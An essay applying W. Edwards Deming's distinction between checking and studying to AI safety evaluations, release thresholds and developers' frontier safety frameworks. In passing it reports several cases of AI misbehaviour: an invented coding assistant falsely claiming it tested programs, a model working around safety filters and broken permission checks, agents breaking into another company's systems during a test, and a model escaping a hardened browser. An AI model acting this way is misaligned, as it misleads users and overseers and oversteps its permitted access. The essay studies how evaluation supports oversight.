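# Deming's "study" versus "check" in AI safety evaluation: pass/fail thresholds or a predictive theory of model behaviour

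## What safety evaluations are for, and the choice between deciding and learning

Safety evaluations are tests that developers and outside experts run on AI models to measure what the models can do and how they tend to behave. The leading AI companies run them before releasing a new model, and the results help determine whether the model is released and with which safeguards. Evaluators can also use the results to learn how well anyone understands the model, by comparing them with forecasts written before the test. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming, working on industrial quality control, distinguished checking a result against a standard from studying it against a theory, and his terms "check" and "study" fit AI evaluation well.

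### What evaluators test and measure

Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report by experts from Chinese and foreign institutions, defines the frontier by capability alone. It sets no minimum for model size or training compute, because the boundary moves as the technology improves.

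Developers train a frontier model by adjusting billions or trillions of numerical parameters, not by writing its behaviour line by line, and they cannot always predict which behaviours will result (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). People therefore test the trained model. In *Safety by Measurement*, a review of evaluation methods, Grey and Segerie (2025) write that an evaluation needs a specific property or risk to assess, a method for gathering evidence about it, and a way to draw conclusions from that evidence.

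*AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that tests measure proxies for the real risk. Instead of staging a biological attack to see whether a model would help, evaluators might test whether it answers virology questions correctly, or whether people plan a task faster with it than without it. Someone then has to judge how well the proxy reflects the actual danger.

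Evaluators distinguish between capability and propensity. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try as hard as they can to make it succeed. They give it tools, try many phrasings and sometimes retrain it, because they want an upper bound on the harm it could help to do. Success shows that the model has the capability, but failure may only mean that the testers didn't find the right way to ask. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It gives a score of 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions that include images, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts.

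A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do unprompted. A model may be able to write malicious code but never do so unless a user asks, so neither a test of its coding skill nor a record of its good behaviour would show both the ability and the tendency. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model for programming, describes unsafe propensities as tendencies that emerge without being taught and conflict with the model's intended use. Monitoring of Mythos 5.1's use inside Anthropic found that it worked around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses.

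*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) argues that judging the likelihood of harm requires measuring both abilities and propensities, because a dangerous ability matters more in a system inclined to use it. In practice the two are hard to separate. A model gives more true answers if it knows more or if it more often reports what it knows, so a rising truthfulness score need not mean that the model has become more honest, as Grey and Segerie warn. Conversely, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) tested models on traits such as risk aversion and introversion, and found that systems with similar abilities differed predictably in task performance because their propensities differed.

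Results also depend on which version of the model is tested. Developers save versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, or "snapshots" at Anthropic. Anthropic generally tests several and bases its final judgement on both the version it plans to release and the trend leading up to it. Several of the biological results for Mythos 5.1 come from an earlier checkpoint without the usual trained refusals, because refusals would have made the model score below its actual ability.

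### How results reach a release decision

When developers release a major model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the model, the evaluations and their results. The card for Mythos 5.1 covers seven areas, including cyber capabilities, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) and the catastrophic risks named in Anthropic's safety policy.

Many developers have published policies that set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. No single test score shows whether a model has reached such a level. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report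 from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual process. Analysts combine raw evaluation results with expert judgement about how an attack might unfold to assess whether the model has the capability. Their assessment then informs decisions about safeguards and further development.

Some policies go further and contain a release gate, a rule that allows a model's release only if its evaluation results meet a stated condition. Amazon's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), bars public release of a model above a critical threshold unless safeguards are in place. Under the framework, senior leaders review the tests of those safeguards as part of a "go/no-go decision".

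Evaluation results can also change a release when no rule requires it. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release after tests showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners, for defensive work. The company's policy on catastrophic risk did not require this restriction, which it chose as a precaution.

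### One result and two forecasts

A release decision does not use all the information an evaluation provides, as an invented case illustrates. A developer is about to release a coding assistant that sometimes reports having tested a program when it has not. The developer has decided in advance to tolerate such false reports in at most 5% of tasks. Evaluators run 1,000 tasks and count 30 false reports, a rate of 3%, so the model passes.

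Two teams had written down forecasts before the test. One predicted 3%. The other had designed a change in training meant to eliminate the behaviour, and predicted 0.1%, or one false report in the whole run.

A check compares a result with a standard to decide pass or fail. Here the result passes because 3% is below the 5% threshold, regardless of what either team predicted. A study compares the result with a prediction made beforehand, in order to revise the theory behind the prediction. A "theory" here is any stated account, statistical or causal, that yields predictions about cases not yet observed. The team that predicted 0.1% was wrong by a factor of 30. Chance is a very unlikely explanation, since a model with a true rate of 0.1% would practically never produce thirty false reports in a thousand tasks.

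That team needs to find out why. The change in training may work only on short tasks, or the team may have tried it out on programs so simple that the old model would have behaved well on them too. The team can't tell from the pass mark which explanation is right, and the difference matters a lot if the team is about to use the same method on the next model, which will get longer tasks and less supervision.

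The team that correctly predicted 3% may still not understand what causes the behaviour, because it could have copied the rate from the previous model. To show that it understands the cause, the team would need to make further accurate predictions, preferably in conditions where copying the previous model's rate would give the wrong answer.

A model can pass or fail whether or not the forecast of its behaviour was right. If the evaluators had counted 80 false reports, matching a team's predicted rate of 8%, the model would fail but the team's theory would stand. Even a team that correctly predicts a rate of 40% should not ship the model.

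Checking can also require more data than studying, because a test too small to clear a model may still be large enough to refute a prediction about it. Suppose the evaluators had run only 100 tasks and counted three false reports. The measured rate would still be 3%, but the pass would be less reliable, because a model with a true rate of exactly 5% would give three or fewer false reports about a quarter of the time. The same result would be strong evidence against the forecast of 0.1%. If that forecast were correct, fewer than two in ten thousand such tests would produce three or more false reports.

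### Releasing a model and learning from it

People often confuse two uses of an evaluation result, deciding whether to release a model and learning about that model and later ones. The confusion is natural because both uses start from the same number. CSET's *Why Evaluate Large Language Models?* lists deciding whether to use a model for a task separately from understanding where AI is heading.

A developer can decide whether to release a model without establishing whether it has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 had passed the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. The company treated the model as if it had, and applied the matching safeguards. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers did much the same in 2025, adding protections as a precaution because they could not rule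 out that a model had crossed a threshold. This is a sensible way to decide, but it means the developers did not have to find out whether their models had crossed the thresholds.

When to stop testing depends on whether the purpose is to decide or to learn. Anthropic may skip expensive work for models that do not push the frontier, including uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model, because the results would be unlikely to change the risk assessment. Once safeguards for a given threshold are in place, the company may also spend less time on whether the model has crossed it. This is reasonable if the purpose is to decide, but it gives up a chance to learn, because a trial that could not have changed the release decision might still have shown that the company's expectations about the model were wrong. The Frontier Model Forum does describe testing to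 learn, saying that developers may run evaluations outside the schedule their policies require, for example to find out whether the skill that experts regard as the main obstacle for an attacker really is one.

Decisions also have deadlines, while learning can continue after release. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, estimated how often an unreleased model would misbehave in ordinary use. Those estimates can inform the release decision, and the same measurement is repeated on real conversations after release to see how accurate they were. The estimates can be tested this way only if the model is released, because otherwise there are no real conversations to measure.

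Safety evaluations also guide decisions other than release. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic renamed the section it had previously called "Release decision process", partly because the assessment also informs whether and how to continue training a model. A developer in the middle of a training run needs some idea of what the next checkpoint will be like, and a list of earlier passes is little help in predicting that.

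How much this matters depends on how well tests predict a model's behaviour in use. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release often fail to predict how models behave in the world. In one case they cite, researchers had adjusted language models to sound warm and empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models did, so a pass mark on those benchmarks would have let both kinds through.

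Advocates of thresholds want to use evaluations mainly to make decisions. They would set the threshold in advance and hold the developer to the result. Advocates of prediction want evaluators to predict what a model will do, in numbers where possible, and to revise their theory of the model when they are wrong. Advocates of understanding reply that passing a test or having a good forecasting record is not enough until researchers can explain why a model behaves as it does, which they cannot yet do reliably.

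## Deming's argument for "study" over "check"

Deming developed his ideas about checking and studying in manufacturing, where workers made goods to a specification and inspectors sorted the good from the bad. He thought companies learned far too little from this. His alternative, the plan-do-study-act cycle (PDSA), changed several times between 1950 and 1993. Other people contributed some of its best-known parts, including the written prediction.

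### From Shewhart's circle to PDSA

The cycle began with Walter Shewhart, who pioneered statistical quality control at Bell Telephone Laboratories. In a 1939 book that Deming edited, Shewhart described the usual view of mass production as a straight line in which engineers specify a product, workers make it and inspectors examine it. He joined the line into a circle, so that the inspectors' findings would shape the next specification. He compared specification to making a hypothesis, production to running an experiment, and inspection to testing the hypothesis. In *Foundation and History of the PDSA Cycle*, Ronald Moen traces the idea from Shewhart's circle to Deming's last version. Moen, a statistician, assisted at 70 of Deming's seminars and knew him for more than a decade.

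Deming took his own version to Japan in 1950, at an eight-day seminar for managers and engineers. Companies were used to designing a product, making it and selling it. He added a fourth step after the sale, when some of the most useful evidence would first become available. The company would test the product in service through market research, find out what users thought of it and why other people had not bought it, and then redesign it.

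Japanese companies soon had their own cycle, plan-do-check-act (PDCA). Masaaki Imai, who wrote about Japanese management, said executives had recast Deming's four steps, turning design into "plan", production into "do", sales into "check" and research into "act". Nobody claimed to have made the change. Moen told the Deming Institute (2016) that he had spent over ten years looking into who did. In 1986 he showed the Japanese cycle to an old man who had attended one of Deming's lectures, and the man said they had learned it from Deming. Much later a Japanese expert credited the engineer S. Mizuno, but Moen and his co-author Clifford Norman found no document to confirm it.

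Deming rejected PDCA. At a 1980 round table in Washington, someone asked him how the two circles were related. He answered, "They bear no relation to each other," according to a transcript quoted in *Circling Back* (Moen and Norman, 2010). He suggested that his circle was for management and the other was for a group of people working on local faults. In 1990, commenting on a book manuscript by Moen, Thomas Nolan and Lloyd Provost, he told Moen to call the cycle PDSA, "not the corruption PDCA". He also warned seminar audiences that the English word "check" means "to hold back".

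Deming's objection that "check" means "hold back" is weak as a point about English, because the word also means "verify", which is closer to what Japanese users had in mind. The "hold back" sense does describe a release gate rather well, since a gate is meant to hold a model back. Moen explains the objection more persuasively, arguing that people learn nothing merely by holding something back. An inspector who rejects a bad part has protected the customer but still doesn't know why the part is bad.

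In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), Deming described a cycle in which a team plans a change or a test, carries it out, preferably on a small scale, and observes the effects. The team then studies the results and asks, "What did we learn? What can we predict?" His final version, in *The New Economics* (1993), is shorter. In the Deming Institute's *The PDSA Cycle*, which reproduces the later diagram, the team uses the study step to ask what it learned and what went wrong.

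Neither diagram includes an instruction to write down a prediction before the test. In the 1986 diagram, prediction comes near the end, as something the results make possible, and the 1993 diagram doesn't use the word. According to Moen, he, Nolan and Provost added the requirement in their 1991 book, whose manuscript Deming had read. They asked for a prediction and the theory behind it in the plan step, and made the study step a comparison of the data with that prediction. They reasoned that, besides proof that a change worked in one test, a team needs to be able to predict whether it will work under the different conditions it will meet later. Moen is describing his own contribution, but the wording of Deming's diagrams is consistent with his account.

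They formulated "study" as a comparison with a written prediction, but the reasoning behind it is Deming's, and he had published much of it fifty years earlier.

### Knowledge as prediction

Deming held that a statement conveys knowledge only if it predicts future outcomes, at the risk of being wrong, and fits past observations without failure. People build knowledge by comparing predictions with observations and revising or extending the theory accordingly. *Chanticleer Revisited* (Chapman, 2025) quotes the passage from *The New Economics* along with the fable Deming used to explain it.

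In Deming's story, a rooster named Chantecler crowed every morning and the sun came up, so he concluded that his crowing raised it. One morning he forgot to crow and the sun came up anyway, which showed him that his theory needed revision. Deming's point is that without a theory, the rooster would have had nothing to revise and nothing to learn.

The fable also illustrates what a check can miss. Suppose the farmer had recorded only whether the sun had risen each morning. Every morning would have been a pass, including the one that refuted the rooster's theory. The rooster learned something because he expected darkness and was wrong. He was also lucky, because he had never thought of keeping quiet on purpose to see what would happen. A false theory can have a perfect record if nobody takes it beyond familiar conditions. In the same book, Deming wrote that people discover a theory's inadequacy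 when they extend its application.

Ian Bradbury, who teaches Deming's ideas, sharply distinguishes PDCA from PDSA in a talk that Hunter quotes in *Deming 101*. He regards PDCA, as people usually describe it, as a method of improvement in which any learning "happens by accident". Ordinary science aims at learning without necessarily seeking improvement. In his view PDSA combines the two, because the team makes a change it hopes will help and commits to a prediction about the result.

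Deming got much of this from the American philosopher C. I. Lewis through Shewhart, who had told him how much Lewis's *Mind and the World-Order* (1929) had influenced his own thinking. Lewis argued that even simple concepts involve expectations. When someone calls a marble round, they expect a certain sequence of sensations as they roll it between finger and thumb. Deming (1941) quoted Lewis at length in *Some thoughts on statistical inference* and concluded that nobody can interpret data without making a prediction. He added that a prediction conveys knowledge only if there is evidence for it. He wrote that if he announced it would rain the day after tomorrow, nobody would carry an umbrella, because he had no standing as a weather prophet.

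His main example was a certificate from the National Bureau of Standards, the American measurement laboratory. The Bureau had measured an electrical resistor at 9.9999 ohms and certified the value as correct within 0.005%. Its staff could repeat such a measurement from day to day with about fifty times that precision. They allowed the wider margin because the certificate also covered things they had not measured, including how the resistor would behave after they returned it to its owner, which they judged from years of experience with similar resistors. When a piece of apparatus was too poor for anyone to risk a prediction, the Bureau could instead issue a report, which recorded how the apparatus had behaved in the laboratory and left the owner to guess how it would behave elsewhere.

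In AI evaluation, a table of test scores is a report in this sense. It becomes something like a certificate only when someone predicts, from stated evidence, how the model will behave outside the tests.

### Enumerative and analytic studies

Deming's best-developed argument about what a test can establish is his distinction between enumerative and analytic studies. In an enumerative study, people will act on the material they are studying. For example, a merchant samples a shipload of ore to estimate its worth and decide how much to offer, and doesn't need to know why the ore is rich or poor. The merchant can decide in advance what error is tolerable, say $500 either way, and take enough samples to keep the sampling error within that limit.

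In an analytic study, people will act on the process that produced the material to get better results in future. For example, farmers comparing two varieties of wheat want to know which to sow next year and have no further use for the plots already harvested.

Deming (1975), in *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, tells the two apart by asking whether examining every item would settle the question. It would for the ore, apart from the limitations of the assay, but not for an analytic question. A factory could test everything it made last week and still not know how next week's output will turn out.

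Deming concluded from this that nobody can calculate the risk of making the wrong decision in an analytic study, because nobody has data on future conditions. He thought most textbooks ignored this. Confidence intervals and significance tests apply only to the conditions of the experiment, and two treatments that perform almost equally in one climate may differ greatly in another. Extending the results to other conditions requires knowledge of the subject, whether that is engineering, medicine or another field.

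Deming had seen this in his own consulting. A railway that hauled iron ore ran tests for two years and found little relation between the number of loaded cars in a train and the average weight of ore per car. The finding was useful because the railway's engineers and accountants were confident that it would hold the next year too, which could not have been established by statistical theory.

On another occasion, a large airline wrote to Deming that nine of its new aircraft would have completed 1,250 hours of "thorough testing under all conditions" by the time they entered service. He asked how past tests could cover all the conditions the aircraft would meet. He decided that in future he would make the experts specify the ranges of stress before testing, and would explain that the results held only within those ranges.

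By Deming's criterion, whether to release a model is an analytic question, because running every test in existence would not settle how the model will behave in use. Users will bring tasks that are not on any list, with new tools and new ways of misusing the model. A release test looks enumerative because evaluators run 1,000 tasks, count the false reports and get a figure that is exact for those tasks. If they drew the tasks at random from a longer list, standard formulas give the margin of error for the whole list. The odds given earlier for the invented coding assistant rest on that kind of assumption.

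AI models complicate the comparison because a developer can test a finished model and then release exactly that model to everyone, whereas a factory's next batch may differ from its last. Deming (1942), in *On a classification of the problems of statistical inference*, drew an early version of the distinction, separating predictions about a product that already exists from predictions about one that may not yet exist. Predictions about a finished model are of the first kind, while predictions about a final version based on tests of an earlier checkpoint are of the second. But the mathematics of the first kind assumes a random sequence of measurements, and users' future requests are not a random draw from a test set. Even if the model stays the same, its circumstances change, which Deming's 1975 paper treats as reason enough for caution.

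The distinction also affects which tests evaluators should choose. Deming recommended random sampling for enumerative questions, but for analytic ones he preferred to start with widely different conditions, such as extremes of climate or disease severity, because an overall average can hide the places where a treatment fails. He quoted the statistician S. Koller on ouabain, a heart drug to which patients already taking digitalis respond badly. A doctor would learn little from the drug's average effect across all patients with heart failure, and it is more important to know which patients should not have it. Similarly, an AI evaluator who wants to know where a safeguard breaks down will learn more from a few very different attacks than from a large sample of ordinary requests.

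### When to inspect everything

The third of Deming's fourteen points for managers begins "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality", in the wording of the Institute for Manufacturing's *Deming's 14 points*. He wanted manufacturers to build quality into the product so they would no longer need mass inspection. In a 1972 report to the management of a large company, Deming compared its quality control to a fire department that hopes to arrive before the fire spreads. He agreed that catching a bad carload before it went out was important, but he advised the company to prevent more of these problems from occurring.

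Deming especially disliked acceptance sampling, in which a buyer tests a few items from each delivery and accepts or rejects the whole delivery based on the result. Baudin (2017) recalls that Deming called it a waste of money and said it guaranteed that some customers would get defective products.

However, he supported inspecting every item in some cases, and SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) sets out his rule for when to do so. Let *p* be the average fraction of incoming parts that are defective, *k*₁ the cost of inspecting one part, and *k*₂ the cost of repairing the finished product if a defective part gets into it. Inspecting every part costs *k*₁ per part, while inspecting none costs an average of *p* × *k*₂ per part. The buyer has to replace defective parts either way, so that cost cancels out. The cheapest policy is to inspect every part if *p* is greater than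 *k*₁/*k*₂, and none if it is smaller.

In Deming's manufacturing example, a company makes televisions with 60 integrated circuits each. Testing a circuit costs $0.30, and repairing a set with a bad circuit costs $30, so the break-even defect rate is 0.30/30, or 1 in 100. The actual rate is 15 in 100,000. Skipping the tests would cost less than half a cent per circuit in repairs. The company tests every circuit, so it wastes nearly $18 on each television.

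In his second example, by contrast, a department store should inspect every transaction. Inspecting a transaction costs $0.25 and correcting a mistake later costs $500 on average, so inspection breaks even at 1 mistake in 2,000 transactions. Mistakes occur in 1 transaction in 1,000, so skipping inspection would cost an average of $0.50 per transaction, twice the price of inspection.

The same arithmetic favours testing AI models when a failure would be very expensive. Suppose, for example, that a set of safety tests costs $10 million and would prevent a failure costing $10 billion. The break-even chance of failure is 1 in 1,000, and a developer who thinks the real chance is higher should run the tests on every model. If the tests would catch only half of such failures, the break-even chance rises to 1 in 500. A developer therefore can't use Deming's rule to justify dropping release tests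 because "quality comes from the process".

*p* is hard to know. The rule assumes that the supplier's process is stable, so that its past defect rate is a good guide to the next delivery, and even a buyer who inspects nothing must sample often enough to confirm this. In 1941 Deming wrote that nobody could judge a process stable from fewer than 100 readings. A frontier developer releases only a few models a year and changes its training methods between them. It therefore has too few comparable models to estimate a failure rate, and has to rely on some theory of how the new model differs from the old ones.

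Inspection also puts pressure on inspectors. In *The Deming System of Profound Knowledge*, an excerpt from *The New Economics*, Deming recalls an inspector who kept the proportion of defective items below 10% because she feared that 300 people would otherwise lose their jobs. Others passed items just outside the limit to avoid penalising anyone unjustly. "Fear invites wrong figures", he wrote. Evaluators could be similarly swayed if they know that a launch depends on a rate staying below 5%, particularly when they must judge whether an ambiguous answer counts as a false report.

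### How far the dispute is about words

Defenders of PDCA can reply that Deming was criticizing an oversimplified version of it. In Moen's own description of the 1951 Japanese cycle, the planning step includes a hypothesis about the causes of a problem and possible solutions, and the team returns to planning if the results are unsatisfactory. Kaoru Ishikawa, who did much to spread the method in Japan, taught that good control meant constantly revising the standards in response to customers' complaints and the needs of the next stage of production. A company that did this would learn a good deal even if it called the third step "check".

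Deming did not object to standards. In the 1975 paper he insisted that anyone comparing two treatments must state in advance how large a difference would matter in practice, which is a kind of threshold, and he left that figure to experts in the subject. He also wrote that a safety standard has no meaning for business or legal purposes unless someone defines it in statistical terms.

In the reader comments on Lean Blog's *Words Matter* (2013), one person prefers "study" because "check" can suggest a cursory look to confirm an expected success. Another works in a large organisation where PDCA is already the standard term, though poorly understood, and wonders whether changing it would be worth the trouble.

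Still, the dispute is about more than wording, and some of the evidence comes from PDCA's supporters. When Moen and Norman presented their history in Tokyo in 2009, their Japanese hosts objected strongly. Norman told the Deming Institute that the hosts said PDCA was theirs and that its purpose was to implement a standard. Managers set the goal and the method, workers carry out the plan, and inspection shows whether the standard is in place and working. Moen thinks PDCA is fine for that purpose.

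PDCA and PDSA lead to different actions when a result is good but unexpected. Under PDCA, even as Ishikawa taught it, people revise a standard because of a complaint or a poor result. If they use PDSA with a written prediction, they revise the theory whenever the prediction fails, even if everyone is happy with the outcome. In the invented coding assistant example, a team following PDCA would have standardised its method after the pass, while one following PDSA would have re-examined its failed forecast.

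### How often hospital teams made predictions

Healthcare has adopted PDSA widely, so there is evidence on whether people who say they use the method make predictions. Leis and Shojania (2017) write in *A primer on PDSA* that the P could just as well stand for "predict", but that teams too often follow the steps only as a formality.

In *Systematic review of the application of the plan–do–study–act method*, Taylor, McNicholas and colleagues (2013) found 73 published healthcare studies that used PDSA or PDCA. Of the 47 with enough detail for a full analysis, only 4 explicitly predicted what a change would do. Just 14 studies described a series of cycles in which the lessons of one informed the next, while 29 reported a single cycle.

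The same review offers a rough test of whether the name matters. Among studies that used the term PDSA, 11 of 25 had linked cycles, compared with 3 of 22 that used PDCA. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the different meanings of the terms may help explain this. That is possible, but the numbers are small, and PDSA was the newer term in healthcare, so the teams that used it may have had better training or faced stricter journals. Teams that had read Deming carefully may also have been more likely to choose his term and to follow his method.

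Published articles may leave out predictions that teams did make. *Evolving quality improvement support strategies to improve Plan–Do–Study–Act cycle fidelity* (McNicholas, Lennox and colleagues, 2019) avoided part of this problem by examining 421 cycles that 39 healthcare teams in north-west London recorded as they worked. The result was nearly as poor, with an explicit prediction in 36 (12%) of the 294 fully documented cycles that tested a change or gathered information.

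These teams did improve over three yearly rounds of projects. In the first round, none of 15 cycles had a written prediction. In the second, 3 of 90 did, and in the third, 33 of 189, still only about 18%. The share of cycles that belonged to a linked series rose from zero to 60%. The organisers had first assumed that the method was easy and that, as one of them put it, "you teach people and they use the method". After the first round, they made teams commit to the method when applying, spread the training over the life of a project and gave much more practical help. They made these changes together and also gained experience themselves, so it is impossible to tell what caused the improvement.

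These studies do not show whether predictions lead to better care. Taylor and colleagues did not compare outcomes. Knudsen, Laursen and colleagues (2019), in *Can quality improvement improve the quality of care?*, looked at the reported results of 120 PDSA projects published in 2015 and 2016, and 118 of them reported an improvement. Only 32 had set a numerical target and reached it, while 68 reported an improvement without having set one. Of the 72 projects with adequate records, 57 linked their cycles, but only 26 explained why they expected their change to work. Because 98% of all the projects reported an improvement, those 26 could hardly have reported a higher success rate than the rest.

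## The case for pass/fail thresholds

Most of the hospital teams that adopted PDSA skipped the written prediction. A threshold takes less work to use, because people agree on a limit once and then compare each result with it. AI developers have built most of their safety policies around such limits. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, proposed the approach in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve published policies and finds capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight.

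These policies consist largely of if-then commitments. If a model gains a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or wait until they are ready.

### How a gate works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sets out the whole mechanism for pass/fail thresholds. Version 2.2 took effect in May 2025 and lasted until 2026, when Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short.

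The first step is to name a dangerous capability. One that Anthropic named was giving people with basic technical training significant help with weapons of mass destruction. The company reasoned that this could greatly increase the number of people able to cause such destruction, and it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve as much. Another was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

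Evaluators then choose tests that would reveal the ability. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common approaches. The easiest is to compare the new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer has judged safe. If the new model is consistently weaker, the evaluators can usually stop. Otherwise, they can test a skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work, because an attack would not be feasible without it. The most direct approach is to simulate much of the attack by asking novices to attempt a stand-in for its main steps, with and without the model.

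Next, the developer decides what result would rule the ability out. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to act as though a model had reached a threshold unless its staff could show that this was unlikely. They had to test a version without the usual trained refusals, give it the tools and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use, and check that any failure wasn't caused by a badly designed test. Although the procedure was designed for checking, it included a little of Deming's "study", because staff also had to explain why the tests came out as they did and informally forecast how much the scores would rise before the next full round.

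The policy set no pass marks for the weapons tests. Staff argued their case in a report, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether it was good enough. The test for the automated research thresholds was more definite. Anthropic would conclude that a model had not reached them if it could not complete a wide range of two- to eight-hour programming tasks on its own, since replacing a researcher requires at least that ability.

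The last step is to require safeguards or delay when a model crosses a threshold. A model that crossed the weapons threshold had to meet the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) requirements. Before releasing it, Anthropic had to show that its defences would withstand persistent attempts at misuse, including jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to give answers its developer has trained it to refuse. Anthropic also had to protect the model's parameters from theft by criminals and other non-state groups, and expected this to require 5–10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks. If the full safeguards weren't ready, it could use quicker measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers. Failing that, it would withdraw the model. It would also pause training any equally capable model until the security requirements were met.

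### How other developers set their limits

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document added in May 2026 to meet European and Californian law, explains that staff decide in advance what test performance would suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. A low score can help rule this out. Because a high score isn't proof, staff follow it up with other evidence, such as expert attacks on the model and outside tests. If they still can't rule out a crossing, OpenAI may treat the model as having crossed the threshold, as it has done before.

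OpenAI first applied the Critical level in August 2026, to an upcoming model called Astra. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that after a few days of tests, the company could not rule out that Astra met this definition. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

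By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. The model scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and while taking it Astra also found and used two previously unknown ones. In work led by experts, it broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer running it. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It released Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), and planned to limit the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first.

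The threshold was only one reason for the delay. Shortly before, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks because of that incident, which did not involve Astra. The pause in non-compliant work on Astra is better evidence that the threshold had an effect, because OpenAI announced it together with the finding that Astra might be Critical.

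OpenAI had also defined the dangerous ability more precisely than the safeguards it would require. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the previous model. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so OpenAI had to judge for itself whether 91.5% was enough.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) defines "critical capability levels" and adds "alert thresholds", which are designed to give warning if a model might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. An alert leads to a closer assessment and a response plan. If the model still seems far from the critical level and the risk seems acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, the company may also consider what rival models can do, since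 releasing a dangerous ability adds less risk if people can already get it elsewhere. Both provisions are reasonable, but they give the company a lot of room to let a model go ahead.

Numerical limits leave less room for interpretation. METR singles out xAI and Magic, a smaller developer of coding models, for relying heavily on benchmark scores. In 2025 xAI required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, and to answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests on restricted subjects. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an online critique, calls these limits nearly meaningless as evidence of safety. A model that lies 49% of the time on MASK would meet the first limit. Even when a limit is clear, someone still has to show that staying within it keeps people safe. Under the framework xAI adopted in June 2026, the final decision reflects an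 overall judgement of the evidence (xAI, 2026).

### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, makes thresholds part of a wider rule on acceptable risk. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that it has not reached. They may develop, release or use a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. The June 2026 xAI framework repeats this rule almost word for word and adds a safety margin.

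California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. In the passages METR quotes from both texts, lawmakers leave developers to decide how much risk is too much.

Developers can therefore comply while setting very different limits. METR's *Safety & Security Framework*, a template for signatories of the European code, offers a limit for cyberattacks. A model would be unacceptable if it could carry out attacks of the scale and sophistication usually associated with states, on its own and for no more than human experts would cost. A cautious developer could set the limit well below that, because a model far less capable than a state could still seriously damage a hospital or a small company.

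### Why fix the limit beforehand

A developer that has spent months on a model has strong reasons to release it, and test results usually leave room for argument. Suppose the invented coding assistant had given false reports in 6% of tasks. Without a limit, the developer could decide that the tasks were unusually hard, or that 6% was tolerable because a competitor's assistant was worse. Either might be true, but the developer would be judging these claims when it most wanted to believe them. With a published limit of 5%, it would have to fix the model or publicly change the limit.

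Developers can also write exceptions in advance. In his talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), who leads policy work at METR, describes one from METR's original proposal. A developer could continue past its own limits if it came to think that the danger from AI was already intolerable and that stopping would only make things worse, perhaps because equally dangerous models were available elsewhere. It would then have to tell the authorities and the public how high it thought the risk was, and press for government intervention.

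With a fixed limit, people still have a motive to reach a convenient conclusion, and the pressure can shift to the measurement, as it did for Deming's inspector. This is a good reason to have someone outside the launch team do the counting.

Outsiders can also check whether a company has kept to a limit. When xAI published results for a coding model, it said the MASK results were not a serious concern because it didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant. A critic pointed out that xAI's policy contained no such exception. The limit was a poor one, but it was definite enough for a reader with no access to the company to notice that xAI had made an exception.

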